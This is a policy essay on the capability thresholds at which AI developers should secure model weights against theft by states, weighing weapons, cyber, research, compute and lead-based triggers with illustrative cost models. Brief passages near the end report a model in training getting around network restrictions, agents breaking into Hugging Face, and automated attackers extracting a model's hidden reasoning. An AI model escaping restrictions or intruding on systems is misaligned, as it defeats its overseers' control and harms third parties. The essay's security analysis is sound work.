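Weapons uplift is hard to measure because the most informative tests are slow. Anthropic found that stronger models were available by the time laboratory studies ended. Because of this uncertainty, it applied safeguards before it was sure that a model had crossed a threshold, so in practice a weapons trigger takes effect earlier than the written threshold implies. Nuclear uplift is even harder to measure, and OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from the categories that trigger specific safeguards, partly because nobody can fully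 study their development outside a classified setting. A company's weapons trigger therefore mostly covers biological weapons and could miss a model that mainly helped a nuclear program.

Tests of cyber capability give clearer results, since an attack on a test system either works or fails. But Astra scored 100 percent on one public test of its ability to exploit known flaws, so the test could no longer separate it from a stronger model. OpenAI also worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, and built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Someone still has to decide what counts as "many" systems or a "hardened" one. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical to designating the model.

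A cyber trigger has another advantage, because a rise in hacking ability makes a model more attractive to steal and may also leave its developer less secure. Hacktron's researchers used one company's model to get into another's systems. As models like this spread, a developer's existing defenses may stop fewer attackers. RAND's 2024 report describes attackers by their specialists, time and budget, but a small team with a strong model may now manage what used to take a larger one.

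OpenAI uses two signs to identify a Critical model in AI research. The earlier sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The later one is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm the later sign, it would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate, and a state could have stolen the responsible model at any time during the wait. A model reaches the High level much earlier, when it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That would be a better time to start building security against states, though OpenAI currently requires only its ordinary High controls at that point.

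Training compute is easy to calculate in advance, but it is only a rough guide to a model's value or danger. OpenAI already works with rules based on compute and rules based on capability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under Californian and European rules that apply to models above certain amounts of training compute, while the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* depend on what a model can do.

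A developer's lead over its rivals reflects a state's motive to steal its model more directly than compute does, because a state gains little by stealing a model no better than one it already has. But a developer can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it can't be sure how far ahead it is. Using lead as the trigger would also hold the leader to the highest security standard even if its model could do no serious damage. A company in second place might never have to meet that standard, although its model could be nearly as useful and easier to steal.

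For theft by states, the relevant lead is a model's lead over those the state can already run on its own machines. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain stricter than the other developer. This makes sense for state theft if the other system's weights are publicly available. If the other developer keeps its weights private, a state would still have to steal one of the two models.

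### The best defense of the weapons trigger

A supporter of the weapons trigger can argue from harm rather than motive, since a state that steals a model for hacking also gets its help with weapons. Whether this justifies state-level security depends on who steals the model and what happens to the copy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that state-level security costs 10 units and lowers the chance of theft from 30 to 10 percent. It then prevents, on average, 0.2 times the harm from a theft, so it is worthwhile if that harm exceeds 50 units.

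| Case | Harm from other uses | Expected harm from weapons | Harm prevented | Worth a cost of 10? | Does a weapons trigger apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with a partial program steals the model | 20 | 60 | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| State with a mature program steals it and keeps it safe | 20 | 5 | 5 | No | Yes |
| State with a mature program steals it and may leak it | 20 | 55 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
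| State steals a valuable model with no weapons uplift | 70 | 0 | 14 | Yes | No |

The defense works well in the first case. A state with a partial weapons program might want the model only for hacking, but its government could give a copy to its weapons scientists the next day. Without the 60 units of harm from weapons, the security would prevent only 4 units of harm, too little to justify its cost. North Korea may be a real example.

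It also works if the thief might lose the copy. In the third row, the weights have a 10 percent chance of reaching someone who would use them to do 500 units of damage, which adds 50 to the expected harm. That chance is hard to estimate. A state would have good reason to guard a model it worked hard to steal, but it would also want many hackers, analysts and engineers to use it, and the model could leak from each place that holds a copy.

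The benefit of preventing a leak is temporary, though. If a developer publishes an equally capable model seven months later, security has delayed the spread of the weapons capability by only seven months. That delay is still useful, but security would be much more useful if developers agreed not to publish such models.

The defense fails in the second row. A mature program that gains little from the model does little extra damage with it, so the help with weapons can't justify the security. This failure matters less than it may seem, for two reasons. First, a developer has to protect the same weights against every state at once, and one state with a partial program may be enough to justify the security. Second, CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and even a mature program could do more with those if a model accelerated its work.

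The fourth row is a much bigger problem. A model can be extremely useful for hacking or AI research before it reaches the weapons threshold. A weapons trigger then leaves it without state-level security, even though its theft would do enough damage to justify the cost of that security. Estimating the harm from weapons can't fix this, because the model provides no weapons uplift. Astra may be such a model if it is still some way below the level at which OpenAI would expect it to help a state's weapons program.

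A supporter could reasonably reply that theft for espionage or economic gain does not threaten mass death, so a developer should not have to pay for SL4 to prevent it. This shifts the question from the thief's motive to the harms a safety policy should cover. But it is hard to exclude a Critical cyber model even from a policy that covers only catastrophes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it set the Critical level because attacks on military or industrial systems could be catastrophic.

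### Protecting too late and too early

If a developer adopts state-level security a month too late, the thief keeps the copy, and the money spent afterwards protects only later models. Adopting it a year too early means paying for a year of unneeded protection, but the developer will already have the equipment, procedures and trained staff when a model needs them.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much time, staff and computing power it takes to add protection in a hurry. Besides the two-week pause in training, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring required additional computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of that needed to run the monitored models. A significant number of research tasks were still on hold in mid-August. The Indian Express reports that an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security that month. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*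 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around network restrictions on September 20.

These figures don't measure what SL4 would require, because OpenAI took most of the measures to control its own models after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It would have needed monitoring even if no state had ever tried to steal anything. But encryption, isolation and limits on access both help control models and protect them from theft, and a company that has to rebuild its systems during training will lose research time for either purpose.

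Early protection also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April, argued that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so close. A developer that protects its models long before its rivals do could fall behind them, and the most capable model would then belong to a company with weaker security.

Suppose state-level security costs c per month, going without it raises the chance of a theft by h each month, and a theft would do damage D. Waiting another month saves c but adds h × D in expected damage, so the security is worth having once D exceeds c/h. If c is 2 units and h is 1 percent, the threshold is 2/0.01 = 200 units.

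The developer has to start building before then. If D doubles every six months and construction takes a year, D will quadruple during the work. To be ready when D reaches 200, the developer should start when D is 50.

Suppose the developer waits until D is 200 to begin installing the security. Over the next year, the extra chance of theft adds up to about 11 percent (1 − 0.99^12), and by the end a theft would do 800 units of damage. If the developer instead installs the security when D is 50, and D then stops growing, it spends 2 units a month to prevent 0.5 units of expected damage, wasting 18 units over a year. With these numbers, being late is the worse mistake. If the monthly chance of theft were 0.1 percent, the break-even point would rise to 2,000, and waiting would make sense for much longer.

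A developer also has a reason to wait longer than the public would want, because it pays for early protection while others bear most of the damage from a stolen model. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI urged governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. A requirement that applied to every developer would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of acting early.

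### Using several triggers

A developer could adopt state-level security as soon as a model crosses any one of several capability thresholds, much as OpenAI already does with its High controls.

This rule makes late protection less likely. Suppose each of three triggers has a 40 percent chance of missing the moment when a model becomes worth guarding. If the misses were independent, all three triggers would fail together only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4^3). The true figure would be higher because the misses would not be independent. A team that failed to draw out a model's full abilities would probably underrate it in all three areas.

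Requiring protection when a model meets any one of three triggers causes more false alarms. If each trigger has an independent 10 percent chance of applying too early, the chance that at least one does is about 27 percent (1 − 0.9^3). The most sensitive trigger also determines when protection begins. If a developer added a compute limit that every new frontier model exceeded, every new model would require protection regardless of its results on the tests of weapons, cyber and research ability.

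Compute is more useful as an early warning than as a trigger on its own. A large planned training run, or a model at the High level in cybersecurity or AI research, could oblige a developer to start building security against states. The developer would need that security in place once a model showed a strong result in any one of weapons uplift, cyber capability or AI research. It could relax the requirement if a freely available model already matched its own in the ability that caused concern.

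Under such a rule, OpenAI would have begun the work by February 2026 and needed the security in place for Astra in August. It might well have missed that deadline. More triggers don't help a company that hasn't decided what to do when one applies. Stelling and colleagues found that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. They recommend that each risk threshold come with a matching standard for the safeguards, and that developers stop if they can't meet it. For theft by states, that would mean naming a security level such as SL4 next to each threshold, as Google DeepMind does, and having outsiders check whether the company has reached it.

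Protecting the weights also does not prevent distillation, in which a state trains its own model on another model's outputs. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI reports that automated attackers in an internal test recovered the hidden reasoning of GPT-6 Astra in 54 percent of attempts with its original safeguards. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure was 0.2 percent. Such reasoning is valuable for training a copy, so a state could have gained some of Astra's abilities without stealing the weights. A capability threshold that triggers protection against states should also trigger defenses against distillation.
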